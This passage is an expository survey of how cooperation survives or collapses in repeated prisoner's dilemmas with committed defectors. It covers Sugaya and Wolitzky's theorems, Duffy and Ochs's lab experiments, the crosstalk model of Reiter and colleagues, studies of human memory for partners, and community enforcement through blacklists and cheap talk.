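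This is hard to arrange when the number of defectors could vary widely. With 25 expected defectors, the true number will usually lie between 15 and 35. If payoffs halved with every extra defector, they would fall by a factor of about a million across this range, and few of the likely cases would leave any cooperation worth having. If payoffs fell more gently, Alice could defect and lose little.

The theorem requires the halving only on average, so its limit for 25 defectors is as high as 0.16. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether any strategy reaches that limit. They also considered strategies that remain optimal even if a player learns the true number of defectors. For these strategies, payoffs must halve at every step, and the limit for 25 expected defectors drops to about 0.000004.

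The damage comes from uncertainty about how many players are committed defectors, not from the defections themselves. Suppose everyone knows that exactly 100 of 10,000 players always defect, but not which ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that sufficiently patient players could then cooperate with everyone and average about 0.98. The players would tolerate the 100 defectors and punish only if they detected a 101st. If each player is instead a committed defector with probability 1%, so that 100 is only the expected number, the limit is about 0.08.

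This uncertainty remains in a larger population. If each player is independently a committed defector with a fixed probability, the number of defectors becomes less predictable as the population grows, even though their share becomes more predictable. Alice's choice changes the number by only one, so her choice becomes harder to notice and the limit on cooperation falls towards zero.

*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, extends the argument to a wider class of games. The more general formula is looser, with limits twice as high for G = L = 1. At those values it rules out nothing when one defector is expected, but the limit is still only 0.32 for 25 expected defectors and 0.16 for 100.

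The published theorem also holds if players can observe everyone's past actions perfectly, as long as they must choose their own action without knowing whom they will meet. Even a complete public record does not help Bob if he cannot tell which entry belongs to his current partner.

### Ways out for anonymous players

Agents can limit the damage by interacting in smaller groups, which are less likely to contain a committed defector. Suppose 1% of players are committed defectors and each additional member adds equally to a group's opportunities to interact. For very patient players using the contagious strategy, Sugaya and Wolitzky put the best group size at about 100. At that size, only 37% of groups would contain no defector and so keep cooperating. With G = L = 1 and the best strategies they conjecture to be possible, the best size rises to about 200.

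Just making some pairs of players more likely to meet than others does not help much. For G = L = 1, the theorem still holds if the most likely pair is less than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely pair.

Another option is to give players some information about their current partner. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, also found that a small fraction of committed agents destabilizes earlier mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. They constructed a combination of strategies that survives such agents, but its players see a public record of a few of their partner's past actions towards others. Players who recognize each other and meet often enough can avoid the problem without a public record by treating each pair as a separate game.

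### What people do in fixed and random pairs

Duffy and Ochs tested in the laboratory whether people cooperate under the conditions of Kandori's theorem. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. These payoffs correspond to G = L = 1. Each session lasted about 100 rounds, divided into games of random length that averaged ten rounds.

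In one treatment, subjects kept the same partner throughout a game and got a new one for the next. In the other, the computer paired them at random every round and told them nothing about their partner. For each treatment, Duffy and Ochs ran four sessions with groups of 14 and three with groups of 6. They checked that the contagious strategy is an equilibrium at these payoffs for every even group size up to 30, so in theory subjects could have cooperated fully in both treatments.

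| Share of choices that were cooperative | Fixed pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 14, first half of session | 46% | 11% |
| Groups of 14, second half | 63% | 5% |
| Groups of 6, first half | 40% | 18% |
| Groups of 6, second half | 63% | 12% |

In the first round, 48% of subjects in the larger groups cooperated under fixed pairing and 43% under random pairing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two treatments diverged as subjects gained experience. Group size had no significant effect, although a defection should get back to the person who started it much sooner in a group of six than in a group of 14.

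Duffy and Ochs also switched the matching rule partway through four other sessions. Groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs largely stopped as soon as random pairing began. Groups that had learned to defect under random pairing cooperated much more once they had fixed partners. The current matching rule therefore mattered more than past experience.

Everyone could see the random number that decided whether a game continued, so subjects could have used it to coordinate amnesties of the kind Ellison proposed. Some did try to restart cooperation, but at the beginning of each new game. Cooperation rose briefly and then collapsed, and these recoveries shrank as the few subjects who attempted them gave up.

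The theory of committed defectors may explain the collapse. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 subjects how many of the other 13 people in their group would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single game. A third said they would never cooperate, and the rest required eight cooperators on average. The number who refused ranged from three to seven per session, and subjects could not know it in advance. When the same groups then played repeatedly in random pairs, they cooperated in only 4% of choices.

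Fixed pairing did not remove such people either. In three of the four sessions with groups of 14, one or two subjects cooperated in fewer than 10% of rounds. Cooperation declined somewhat during each game as their partners began to retaliate, but it recovered when everyone changed partners. The share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a game also tended to rise over the session. This fits containment, in which victims retaliate against the partner who cheated them but start by cooperating with the next one. But the averages cannot show whether some victims kept defecting after they changed partners.

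The comparison also changes two things at once. People in fixed pairs know whom they are punishing, and they meet that person again in the next round. Under random matching in a group of 14, the next meeting with the same partner has a weight of only 0.41, while grim trigger requires 0.5 at these payoffs. Even if subjects had recognized everyone, punishing only the partner who cheated them would not have been enough to deter cheating. In groups of six the weight is 0.64, so recognition could have made a difference there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the anonymous threat fails in practice, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from anonymity.

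More information about anonymous partners raised cooperation only a little. When subjects in groups of 14 saw what their current partner had done in the previous round, they cooperated in 17% of choices, compared with 7.5% without this information, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they saw the average payoff of their partner's previous pair, which hints at whether defection has begun to spread, the rate was 18%, and that increase was significant. Both rates were far below the 55% that fixed pairs reached over whole sessions.

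Duffy and Ochs cite a review by Andreoni and Croson of other experiments, which used public-good games with a known number of rounds. Fixed groups contributed more than groups that changed every round in only some of them. Each contribution in these games benefits the whole group, so even people who stay together cannot withhold cooperation from just one member.

Camera and Casari's experiment is a closer comparison. Its subjects also changed partners at random, but in groups of four they could expect to meet the same person again soon. They cooperated more when they could see histories with names.

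## Separate memories for each partner, and what happens when they mix

The subjects who saw named histories in Camera and Casari's experiment could punish the partner who cheated them and leave everyone else alone, which anonymous players cannot do. If agents do this without error, a committed defector cannot make anyone defect against a third party. Reiter and colleagues modeled agents that sometimes act on their record of the wrong partner. In their model, even rare mix-ups eventually turn every tit-for-tat player into a defector, while more forgiving players can keep cooperating.

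### Fifteen pairs out of 120

Suppose 15 agents, including Alice and Bob, play tit-for-tat with a separate memory for each partner, and the 16th, Charlie, never cooperates. After Bob first meets Charlie, his record of Charlie changes to D and stays there. His record of Alice is still C, because only her own moves can change it. Her record of him is also C, so they go on cooperating.

The same reasoning applies to all 105 pairs that don't include Charlie. Defection occurs only in his 15 pairs, regardless of the order in which agents meet or how long the game lasts.

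At first, Charlie gains more than he would against the contagious strategy, where he met only 3.8 cooperators on average before everyone was defecting. With separate memories, he exploits all 15 partners once each, because none of them can warn the others. He needs about 50 rounds of random matching to meet them all, and after that he earns only 1 point per round.

### A mistake inside a pair

Containment does not restore cooperation between two players once it breaks down. If Alice defects by accident against Dave, another tit-for-tat player, the two start taking turns exploiting each other and average 2 points per meeting instead of 3. No one else suffers, but the two cannot escape this pattern without another mistake. If every player occasionally makes mistakes, tit-for-tat pairs cooperate only half the time in the long run. The rate would be the same in the run without Charlie, so these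 defections are not evidence against containment.

Generous tit-for-tat ends such quarrels because one of the two eventually forgives. In the model by Reiter and colleagues, one random pair plays at a time. For N players with k partners each, they calculate that a single mistake takes an average of

1 + Nk(1 − q)/(2q)

games to disappear, where q is the probability of forgiving a defection. For 16 players who all meet each other and q = 1/3, this is 241 games. Each pair plays about once in 120 games, so Alice and Dave make up after about two more meetings. At q = 0.1, they need about nine.

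Forgiveness also benefits Charlie. At q = 1/3, his partners cooperate with him a third of the time, and he averages 2 points instead of 1. With perfect memory and no mistakes, tit-for-tat is therefore the better response to him.

### How crosstalk lets defection out

The model represents a player's memory of each partner as a separate automaton, whose state, C or D, determines the player's next move towards that partner. For both forms of tit-for-tat, the state becomes C whenever the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, it becomes C with probability q, which is 0 for plain tit-for-tat.

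Before each encounter, crosstalk occurs with probability γ, and the player then acts on the state towards the previous partner. If γ is above 0, a defection can escape from Charlie's pairs as follows:

1. Charlie defects against Bob, whose state towards Charlie is now D.
2. Bob meets Alice next. Crosstalk occurs, so he acts on his state towards Charlie and defects.
3. Alice cooperated, so Bob's state towards her is C after the encounter. Her state towards him is now D.
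4. When they meet again, Alice defects against Bob, even if no further crosstalk occurs. If she meets Dave first, crosstalk may make her defect against him too.

Bob's error lasts for a single encounter, but the damage persists because Alice correctly remembers that he defected against her. She would have to forgive him to repair the damage, since a better memory would not help.

### Why any crosstalk defeats tit-for-tat

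Universal defection is an absorbing state for tit-for-tat players, meaning they cannot leave it once they reach it. If every automaton is in state D, everyone defects, so every update produces another D. Crosstalk only replaces one D with another, so it doesn't change this.

Universal cooperation is not an absorbing state while Charlie is present. He puts the automaton that each partner keeps for him into state D, and crosstalk can carry that state into other pairs. The players may recover many times, but there is always some sequence of encounters that leads to universal defection, and if they play for long enough, one will eventually occur.

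The long-run equations confirm this. Let y be the probability that one tit-for-tat player is in state C towards another. Alice is in state C towards Bob only if he cooperated at their last meeting. With probability 1 − γ, he acted on his state towards her. With probability γ, he acted on his state towards his previous partner, who was Charlie in 1 case out of 15. Since Bob's state towards Charlie is always D,

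y = (1 − γ)y + γ(14/15)y.

At γ = 0, any value of y solves this equation, so the players keep whatever level of cooperation they started with. At any γ above 0, the only solution is y = 0.

But the collapse can be slow. For 16 players who all meet each other, the model's equations imply that at γ = 0.05 each pair has to meet about 200 times before cooperation outside Charlie's pairs falls by half. At γ = 0.5, about 12 meetings are enough. An experimenter who stopped after a few dozen meetings might therefore conclude that defection was contained when it was still spreading slowly.

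Without Charlie, universal cooperation would also be an absorbing state. A single accidental defection might then spread to everyone or die out. Charlie makes the collapse certain because he reintroduces defection whenever he plays.

### What forgiveness can rescue

Reiter and colleagues illustrated the spread on a 5 × 5 lattice, with Charlie's counterpart in the centre and 24 conditional cooperators around him. Players met only their neighbours, and γ was 0.5. The simulation ran for 2,000 games, or 160 per player on average. When the 24 played tit-for-tat, defection spread outwards from the centre until cooperation died out. With generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3), only players near the defector earned less.

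In a comparison run without crosstalk, a defector among slightly error-prone tit-for-tat players lowered only his neighbours' payoffs. Crosstalk can also spread cooperation. At γ = 0.5, a single player who almost always cooperated raised cooperation among all the error-prone players on the lattice.

Generous tit-for-tat works because players no longer get stuck in universal defection. Even if everyone were defecting, each player would switch to cooperation after a third of encounters, and the partner would return it. Some defection still spreads, but the players forgive most of it before it reaches many others.

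The model's formulas also show how much leaks out when all 16 players meet each other. This table uses q = 1/3 and the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0:

| Crosstalk rate γ | Defection in the 105 pairs without Charlie | How often partners cooperate with Charlie | Charlie's average payoff | The others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 36% | 2.09 | 2.83 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 45% | 2.36 | 2.79 |
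| 0.5 | 6.3% | 63% | 2.88 | 2.71 |

Forgiveness keeps defection rare in pairs that don't include Charlie, even when players act on the wrong state half the time. But Charlie's payoff rises with γ and overtakes the other players'. Crosstalk sometimes makes Bob defect against Alice because he has just met Charlie, but it also makes him cooperate with Charlie because he has just met Alice. The second error is much more common because most of Bob's partners are cooperators.

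Under fixed rules, the population at γ = 0.5 has nearly contained Charlie. If players could imitate whoever earned more, they would tend to copy him, and the containment would not last.

Reiter and colleagues counted a crosstalk rate γ as tolerable if the cooperators earned more on average than the defector. With 16 players and q = 1/3, rates up to 0.41 were tolerable when everyone met everyone, and rates up to 0.85 were tolerable on a circle, where each player has only two partners. The limits for a square lattice and for a network with six partners per player were in between.

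Having fewer partners helps because a player's previous partner is more often also the current one, and crosstalk then has no effect. This happens in half of encounters on the circle, but in only one in 15 when each of the 16 players meets all the others. Defection also spread much faster along one line of the 5 × 5 lattice when pairs on that line met ten times as often as the rest.

Crosstalk spreads defection from Charlie, but in a population of generous players without a committed defector, a higher γ shortened recovery from a single mistake. Nearly all states are still C after one mistaken defection, so crosstalk is more likely to replace the stray D with a C than to copy it.

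### How much to forgive

A population can forgive too much as well as too little. When all players meet each other, cooperators earn at least as much as a single committed defector only if q is no higher than

q_M = 1 − [(b + c(N − 1)) / (c + b(N − 1))] × 1/(1 − γ),

where b and c are the benefit and cost of cooperation. With N = 16, b = 3 and c = 1, this limit is 0.61 without crosstalk and 0.22 at γ = 0.5. It reaches zero at γ = 0.61, beyond which no level of forgiveness keeps the defector from earning more. Below the limit, the population also resists every other strategy that reacts only to a partner's last move.

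Reiter and colleagues also calculated the "most robust" level of forgiveness, the one that gives cooperators the largest payoff advantage over the defector. Without crosstalk this level is zero, because tit-for-tat gives the defector nothing after the first meeting. According to the formulas, for 16 players who all meet, it is about 0.04 at γ = 0.05, peaks at about 0.08 near γ = 1/3, and falls to zero at γ = 0.61.

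The level of forgiveness rises at first because a little forgiveness prevents most of the retaliation that crosstalk would otherwise spread. Once crosstalk is frequent, players can no longer stop all the retaliation from spreading, and Charlie already receives a lot of cooperation by mistake. Forgiving him raises his payoff further, so the players do better by forgiving less.

The most robust level is not the one that contains defection best. At γ = 0.5, the same formulas give these results:

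| Probability of forgiving, q | Defection in the 105 pairs without Charlie | Charlie's average payoff | The others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.059 (most robust) | 35% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.217 (highest sustainable) | 11% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.333 | 6% | 2.9 | 2.7 |

To keep the largest lead over Charlie, the others have to accept defection in a third of their own encounters. More forgiveness would leave them better off, but Charlie would gain even more. They should therefore forgive often if nobody changes strategy, but less if players copy successful strategies.

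Reiter and colleagues tested the second case in simulations where players could copy more successful players and occasionally tried random new strategies. They set b to 10 and c to 1, which favours cooperation far more than the payoffs above. Without crosstalk, a population playing a nearly error-free version of generous tit-for-tat withstood 697 new strategies on average before one replaced it. At γ = 0.5, it withstood only 105. Populations of defectors became harder to replace, with the average rising from 41 to 116. Cooperative strategies still evolved at γ = 0.5 on the circle and the square lattice, but not when everyone met everyone.

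How players mix up their memories matters too. If Bob acts on his state towards a random partner instead of his previous one, defection spreads at a different speed but ends up at the same level. The result is different if he gives Alice a score that puts weight 1 − γ on her last move and γ on the average last move of all his partners. He then cooperates if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise cooperates with probability q.

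With Charlie as the only defector among 15 partners, Alice's score is 1 − γ/15, which never falls below 0.93. At a threshold of 0.5, Bob always cooperates with her, so averaging does not spread defection. However, Charlie's score is 14γ/15, so Bob also cooperates fully with him once γ exceeds 0.54. Consulting a single wrong record could still spread defection, because that record may be Charlie's, whereas one defector barely changes an average.

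### Confusion, forgetting and passing it on

Bob might defect against Alice because he has confused her with Charlie, or he might remember that she cooperated and take out his anger at Charlie on her anyway. Researchers call the deliberate version upstream reciprocity, or "paying it forward" when people pass on kindness. Reiter and colleagues show that both produce the same dynamics in their model, so we cannot tell which is happening from the pattern of defection alone.

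Confusion and vengefulness call for different remedies, though. A confused Bob needs a better memory or fewer partners, while a vengeful Bob already has the information he needs and would have to follow a different rule. Experimenters can tell the two apart by asking Bob what Alice did last time, or by making her last move easier to remember, which should lead only a confused Bob to treat her better.

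A third possibility is that Bob forgets what Alice did and has to guess or follow his usual habit. He may defect against her, but not because Charlie defected. Forgetting makes his treatment of Alice less accurate without spreading defection from Charlie's pairs to hers. Many experiments on memory and cooperation measure forgetting or mental effort, so they test only part of the crosstalk model.

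### How well people remember their partners

*Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Milinski and Wedekind, 1998) reports an experiment in which subjects had to find matching pairs among 32 cards alongside the repeated game. The card task competed for the memory they needed to follow their partner's moves. Subjects with this extra burden played the repeated game less strategically and shifted towards generous tit-for-tat. The crosstalk model predicts that tit-for-tat players should move in this direction. But the subjects had to remember cards, not other partners, so the experiment could not show whether they would have confused one partner with another.

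Soutschek and Schubert (2015), in *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma*, distinguished two kinds of memory demand across three experiments. Subjects got worse at following a strategy when they had to keep replacing old information with new, but not when they had to hold information in mind. Partner-specific memory requires frequent replacement, because each encounter makes one record out of date. A player who fails to update a record will act on an old move by the right partner, which is a different error from acting on a move by the wrong partner.

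Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) studied forgetting more directly in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*. Tit-for-tat depends on people directing their responses at the right partner, and *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* cites their work as showing that imperfect recall can undermine people's ability to do this.

Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, tested whether people have a special memory for cheaters. They found instead that people best remember whichever type of partner is rare in their group, including over repeated encounters and after a long delay. A lone defector among 15 cooperators would therefore be one of the easier partners to remember. As defection spread, defectors would become harder to remember and the remaining cooperators easier.

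Expectations also affect what people remember about their partners. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) found that people remembered cheating better when the partner had a trustworthy-looking face. As the title indicates, a demanding second task did not change the basis of cooperation. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) used a different version of the game, in which players could also pay to punish their partners. In that version, subjects who had to classify tones while playing cooperated less and punished less. Mental load can thus reduce cooperation even when players don't mix up their partners, so a fall in cooperation under load is not evidence of crosstalk.

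The most detailed estimate of how memory for partners fades comes from Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*. They analysed data from 83 people who each played 180 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with up to five partners, who occasionally joined and left. One partner appeared per round, identified only by a face on the screen. The subjects believed they were playing with the other people in the room, but computer programs made all the partners' choices.

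Subjects repeated their partner's previous move in 70% of rounds. They did so less often in larger groups and when more rounds had passed since they last met that partner. Yet they cooperated more in larger groups.

Zajkowski and colleagues explained both results with a model in which memory of a partner's last move shrinks to 0.638 of its strength with every round. In the model, a subject has an 82% chance of correctly recalling a partner's move after one round, 55% after five and 51% after ten, where 50% is guessing. As subjects became less sure of a partner's last move, they relied more on their usual tendency, which for the group as a whole leaned towards cooperation. Forgetting therefore made the group more likely to cooperate with partners who had defected.

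The alternative explanation was that people become kinder in larger groups. The forgetting model predicted the data only slightly better than the next-best model. None of the six models compared allowed one partner's move to affect how a subject treated another, so the analysis would have counted any confusion between partners as forgetting or random choice.

### Playing with two partners at once

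To detect crosstalk in people, an experimenter has to check whether one partner's defection changes how a person treats another partner. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe did this in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* with 316 students in Britain. In one game, a student could pay 2 points to give the partner 4. In the other, the same payment gave the partner 3. One group played only one of these games. A second group played both games with the same partner, and a third played each game with a different partner. Everyone played at least 20 rounds.

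| Share of choices that were cooperative | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-benefit game | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Lower-benefit game | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Students with two different partners cooperated significantly less in both games than students who played only one game. The gap was already present in the first round, before any partner had acted, so it did not begin with one partner's behavior affecting play with the other. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may see playing two games as different from playing one.

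The analysis of how students responded to each partner is more informative. In the higher-benefit game, students with a different partner in each game cooperated 85.8% of the time if both partners had cooperated in the previous round, and 84.2% if only the partner in the other game had defected. Among students who played both games with the same partner, the rate fell from 90.5% to 64.8%. It makes sense to hold the same partner responsible in both games, so this drop is not a memory error.

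The small drop from 85.8% to 84.2% is the most favourable comparison for containment. The regression coefficients give all four comparisons for students with different partners:

| Partner in this game | Partner in the other game | Cooperation, higher-benefit game | Cooperation, lower-benefit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 85.8% | 81.6% |
| Cooperated | Defected | 84.2% | 72.3% |
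| Defected | Cooperated | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Defected | Defected | 20.5% | 21.0% |

In the lower-benefit game, students were about nine percentage points less likely to cooperate with a cooperator if their other partner had defected, but neither of the two coefficients behind this difference was statistically significant on its own. The only significant effect across partners was in the higher-benefit game, where students were more likely to cooperate with a defector if their other partner had cooperated. Charlie benefits from the same kind of error in the crosstalk model.

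If crosstalk caused all of these differences, students would have acted on the wrong partner's move about 2% to 15% of the time. The experiment cannot show whether they did so by mistake or on purpose, but doing it on purpose seems to offer little advantage. When Rossetti and colleagues simulated agents that kept strategies with higher payoffs, the agents learned to link two games with the same partner but hardly linked games with different partners. Adding errors in which agents swapped their two partners' moves lowered cooperation only slightly.

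The students also forgave a good deal, cooperating about 20% of the time even when both partners had defected. But they cooperated only 80% to 90% of the time when both had cooperated. Suppose Charlie joined 15 agents that behaved as the students did in the higher-benefit game, with a crosstalk rate of 15%. According to the equations by Reiter and colleagues, he would lower cooperation in the 105 pairs that didn't include him only from about 59% to 58%, so nearly all the defection in those pairs would occur without him.

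This calculation assumes that people would confuse 15 partners no more often than they confuse two. The students decided on both games at the same time and needed to remember only the previous round. With 15 partners and random matching, an average of 15 rounds would pass between meetings with the same partner. By Zajkowski and colleagues' estimate, people would remember almost nothing of the partner's last move by then.

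## Large populations and actions that fall on everyone

Even perfect partner-specific memory can fail to support cooperation. In a large population, a player who was cheated may not meet the cheater again for so long that the prospect of retaliation deters nobody. In other dilemmas, a player cannot retaliate against one opponent alone, because every action affects the whole group. In both cases, cooperation fails even if defection does not spread from pair to pair, because rational players have a reason to defect from the start.

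### How often a pair has to meet

Under random matching among N players, a given pair meets about once in N − 1 rounds. Suppose Alice and Bob play grim trigger against each other and keep separate records for everyone else. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Alice gains 1 point by cheating Bob and then loses 2 points at each later meeting with him. Nobody else reacts. She is therefore deterred only if she can expect at least half a further meeting with Bob, after discounting. The discounted number of future meetings is δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)], which gives the condition

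δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N + 1).

Personal retaliation can work in a population of N players only if the average game lasts at least (N + 1)/2 rounds. That is 8.5 rounds for 16 players, about 50 for 100 players and about 5,000 for 10,000. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the largest population in which personal retaliation can work is 19 players at δ = 0.9 and 199 at δ = 0.99.

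A few committed defectors hardly change this. If each player has a 1% chance of being one, Alice doesn't know at their first meeting whether Bob will ever cooperate, and the number of meetings she needs rises from 0.5 to 0.505. After that meeting she knows, and Charlie doesn't make her dealings with Bob any worse.

### Names without conversation

Players who recognize each other might also punish defection against others. If Dave learned that Alice had cheated Bob, he could punish her too, and players might pass on such news through their moves. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, showed that passing on news through moves alone does not sustain cooperation when pairs meet rarely and some players may be committed defectors, but that talking to one's partner does.

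In their model, each player is independently a committed defector with a fixed probability ε. Players see who their partner is before they act, and they remember everything, but they observe only their own encounters. The results describe what happens as the population N grows and the discount factor δ approaches 1:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| (1 − δ)N shrinks to 0 | Rational players can cooperate by treating each pair as a separate game |
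| (1 − δ)N grows without limit, no talk | Average payoffs fall to those of mutual defection in every Nash equilibrium |
| (1 − δ)log N shrinks to 0, with talk | Rational players can cooperate |

The first two rows compare the average length of the game, 1/(1 − δ), with the size of the population. If the two grow at the same rate, some cooperation is possible, but usually not full cooperation. In their working paper of January 2020, Sugaya and Wolitzky had ruled out cooperation without talk only when (1 − δ)√N grows without limit. For 10,000 players, that left open whether cooperation was possible in games averaging between roughly 100 and 10,000 rounds.

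### Counting what players can learn

The impossibility result rests on a count of how much information the players' moves can carry:

1. Collective punishment fails when players don't know how many committed defectors there are, as it does among anonymous players. They have to punish individuals.
2. Bob meets Alice too rarely to deter her alone, so other players have to punish her as well.
3. To do that, they must find out that Alice was the one who cheated. But each player learns only one bit per round, namely whether the current partner cooperated or defected.
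4. Monitoring N players takes a number of bits proportional to N, and therefore about that many rounds. If the game is much shorter than that, the punishment comes too late.

The fourth step needs a proof, because a single bit could reflect the conduct of many players. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare the players' types to votes. Suppose N = 10,000 independent votes decide one yes-or-no outcome by majority. Each voter then changes the outcome with a probability of about 1/√N, or 1%. With k outcomes, voters' average influence is highest when they are split into k equal groups that each decide one outcome. That average is about √(k/N), which is 10% for 100 outcomes and becomes large only when k is close to N. A simpler proof gives a looser limit of k/√N, under which 100 bits might have been enough. The working paper's threshold is of the same order of magnitude as those 100 bits.

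A news feed helps only if it is very large. If every player also receives K bits per round, such as the latest moves of K players picked at random, cooperation still disappears when (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit. This result assumes that the feed does not depend on whom the player is about to meet. A random feed mostly covers people whom the recipient will not meet for thousands of rounds. A player who instead learns the current partner's standing, which may take only one bit, can cooperate even in an infinite population.

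The proof also requires the players' types to be independent, because if they were strongly correlated, learning about one player would reveal a lot about the others. The working paper gave a limit for accidental defections, but the 2021 manuscript treats their effect on identifiable players as an open question.

For populations of ordinary size, the theorem rules out less than its wording suggests. With G and L as in the anonymous theorem, the steps of the proof imply that rational players cooperate in at most a share

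(1 − ε) × [(1 + G)/min{G, L}] × √(2 ln 2 / [ε(N − 1)(1 − δ)])

of their moves, weighted by the discount factor, when ε is at most one half. Take the usual payoffs, for which the term in square brackets is 3, and let each player be a committed defector with a probability of 10%. For 10,000 players and δ = 0.9, the limit is 32%. At δ = 0.99 it exceeds 100% and so excludes nothing, and for 100 players it excludes nothing at any δ. Personal retaliation fails at δ = 0.99 among 10,000 players, but these constants leave open whether some cleverer way of signalling through moves could succeed.

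### The shared blacklist

Conversation removes the bottleneck because one meeting can carry news about many people. The messages are "cheap talk", meaning that they cost nothing and bind nobody. Sugaya and Wolitzky's simpler strategy works as follows:

1. Each player keeps a blacklist of those believed to have defected against a rational player.
2. When two players meet, they first exchange blacklists and add each other's names to their own.
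3. They then cooperate, unless the partner is on the list.
4. A player whom an unlisted partner cheats adds that partner to the list.

If Alice starts to defect against everyone, a player finds out either by meeting her or by hearing about her from someone who already knows. The news therefore spreads exactly as fast as defection does under the contagious strategy. Among 16 players, Alice exploits the same 3.8 partners on average before everyone knows, and the threat deters her at the same discount factor of about 0.73. But her victims go on cooperating with each other, because they pass on her name instead of defecting against everyone they meet.

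Applying the same recursion to larger populations gives these approximate figures for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, leaving committed defectors aside:

| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds between two meetings of a pair | 99 | 9,999 |
| Partners Alice can exploit, private records only | 99 | 9,999 |
| Partners Alice can exploit, shared blacklist | 6 | 13 |
| Rounds until everyone knows about her | 9 | 17 |
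| Lowest δ that deters her, private records only | 0.980 | 0.9998 |
| Lowest δ that deters her, shared blacklist | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average game length at these two values | 50 and 6 rounds | 5,000 and 12 rounds |

When the population is 100 times larger, the game must be 100 times as long for personal retaliation to work, but only twice as long with a blacklist.

The thresholds in the theorems show the same contrast. At δ = 0.99, increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 players raises (1 − δ)N from 1 to 100, the working paper's (1 − δ)√N from 0.1 to 1, and (1 − δ)log N only from about 0.05 to 0.09, using natural logarithms. Talk cannot improve much on the logarithmic threshold, because the number of players who know of a defection can at most double each round. Cooperation therefore becomes impossible once log N grows somewhat faster than the average length of the game.

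The messages have to be long, though. An earlier draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), proved that a small vocabulary does not help. The number of possible messages has to grow exponentially with the population, so that one message can record whether each player in a sizeable fraction of the population is in good standing. One bit for each of 10,000 players is 1,250 bytes, which a computer can send easily but is far more than people exchange in small talk.

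Talk sustains cooperation if players play frequently and talk often enough for news to spread through the population before it loses its value. They do not need to talk to the same partners they play with, or as often as they play. But if they talk very rarely compared with how often they play, and each pair seldom meets to play, cooperation collapses as it does without talk.

### Where the simple blacklist breaks down

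These strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, so players may gain a little by departing from them. If Bob defects against Alice because she cheated someone, a carelessly written rule would blacklist him too. An easy fix, suggested in the 2020 draft, is to blacklist players only if they defect against a partner who cooperates in the same encounter.

A harder problem arises in the unlikely case that most players are committed defectors. Suppose Alice has heard so many names that she believes Bob is the only other rational player left. In a large population, they will meet again only after N − 1 rounds on average, so she does better by cheating him, even though he is not on her list. The players could agree to stop cooperating when they learn that few rational players remain. But then each player would have to guess what the others have learned and what they believe about everyone else,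 and cooperation might break down even when there are many rational players.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also constructed an exact equilibrium. All rational players cooperate in the first round, which identifies them as rational. They then spend part of each long block of rounds telling each other who cooperated in the first round, and they cooperate for the rest of the block only if enough players did so. A player who doesn't receive this information in time may defect without punishment, because the others can later establish that it hadn't arrived. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe these strategies as much more complicated and do not claim that they describe how people behave.

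### False reports

A blacklist lets one player damage another's reputation with people neither of them has met. In the basic strategy, the names a player reports do not affect how others treat that player, so someone who names innocent players neither gains nor loses by it. Players therefore have no strict incentive to tell the truth.

The rules above would offer no protection if Charlie told each of his partners that everyone else is a defector. Bob would believe him and defect against Alice, who would add Bob to her blacklist and hear from him that all the others are defectors too. Among 16 players, everyone would be defecting against everyone after about six rounds, as under the contagious strategy.

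Sugaya and Wolitzky rule out this case by assuming that committed defectors are selfish but not malevolent. They acknowledge that their strategies may not remain optimal against every way such players might talk, and they leave open how well reputation systems cope with players who report maliciously.

Their exact equilibrium contains a partial safeguard. Players share each piece of news along with the chain of people who passed it on, as in "I heard from Alice that she heard from Bob". When the news is about Carol, listeners rely on chains that do not include her, so she cannot suppress or alter the evidence of her own conduct. Every encounter also has two witnesses, so no single player can determine what others believe about it.

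But these protections assume that only one player departs from the rules at a time. Several committed liars could support each other's stories. Even with one liar, if the accused denies the accusation, outsiders can conclude only that one of the two is lying. Bob could give his own experience more weight than hearsay, which would protect partners he has already met from false accusations. In a population of 10,000, he has no experience with most players, which is why he needed the blacklist.

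People can also extort others by threatening to make a false report. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2021) models a long-lived principal dealing with a sequence of short-lived agents who talk to each other. An agent can shirk and then demand pay by threatening to tell the others that the principal cheated. Such threats can completely undermine cooperation. Barron and Guo also examine how organizations can deter them, including by investigating the agents' efforts.

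### Looking up a partner's past

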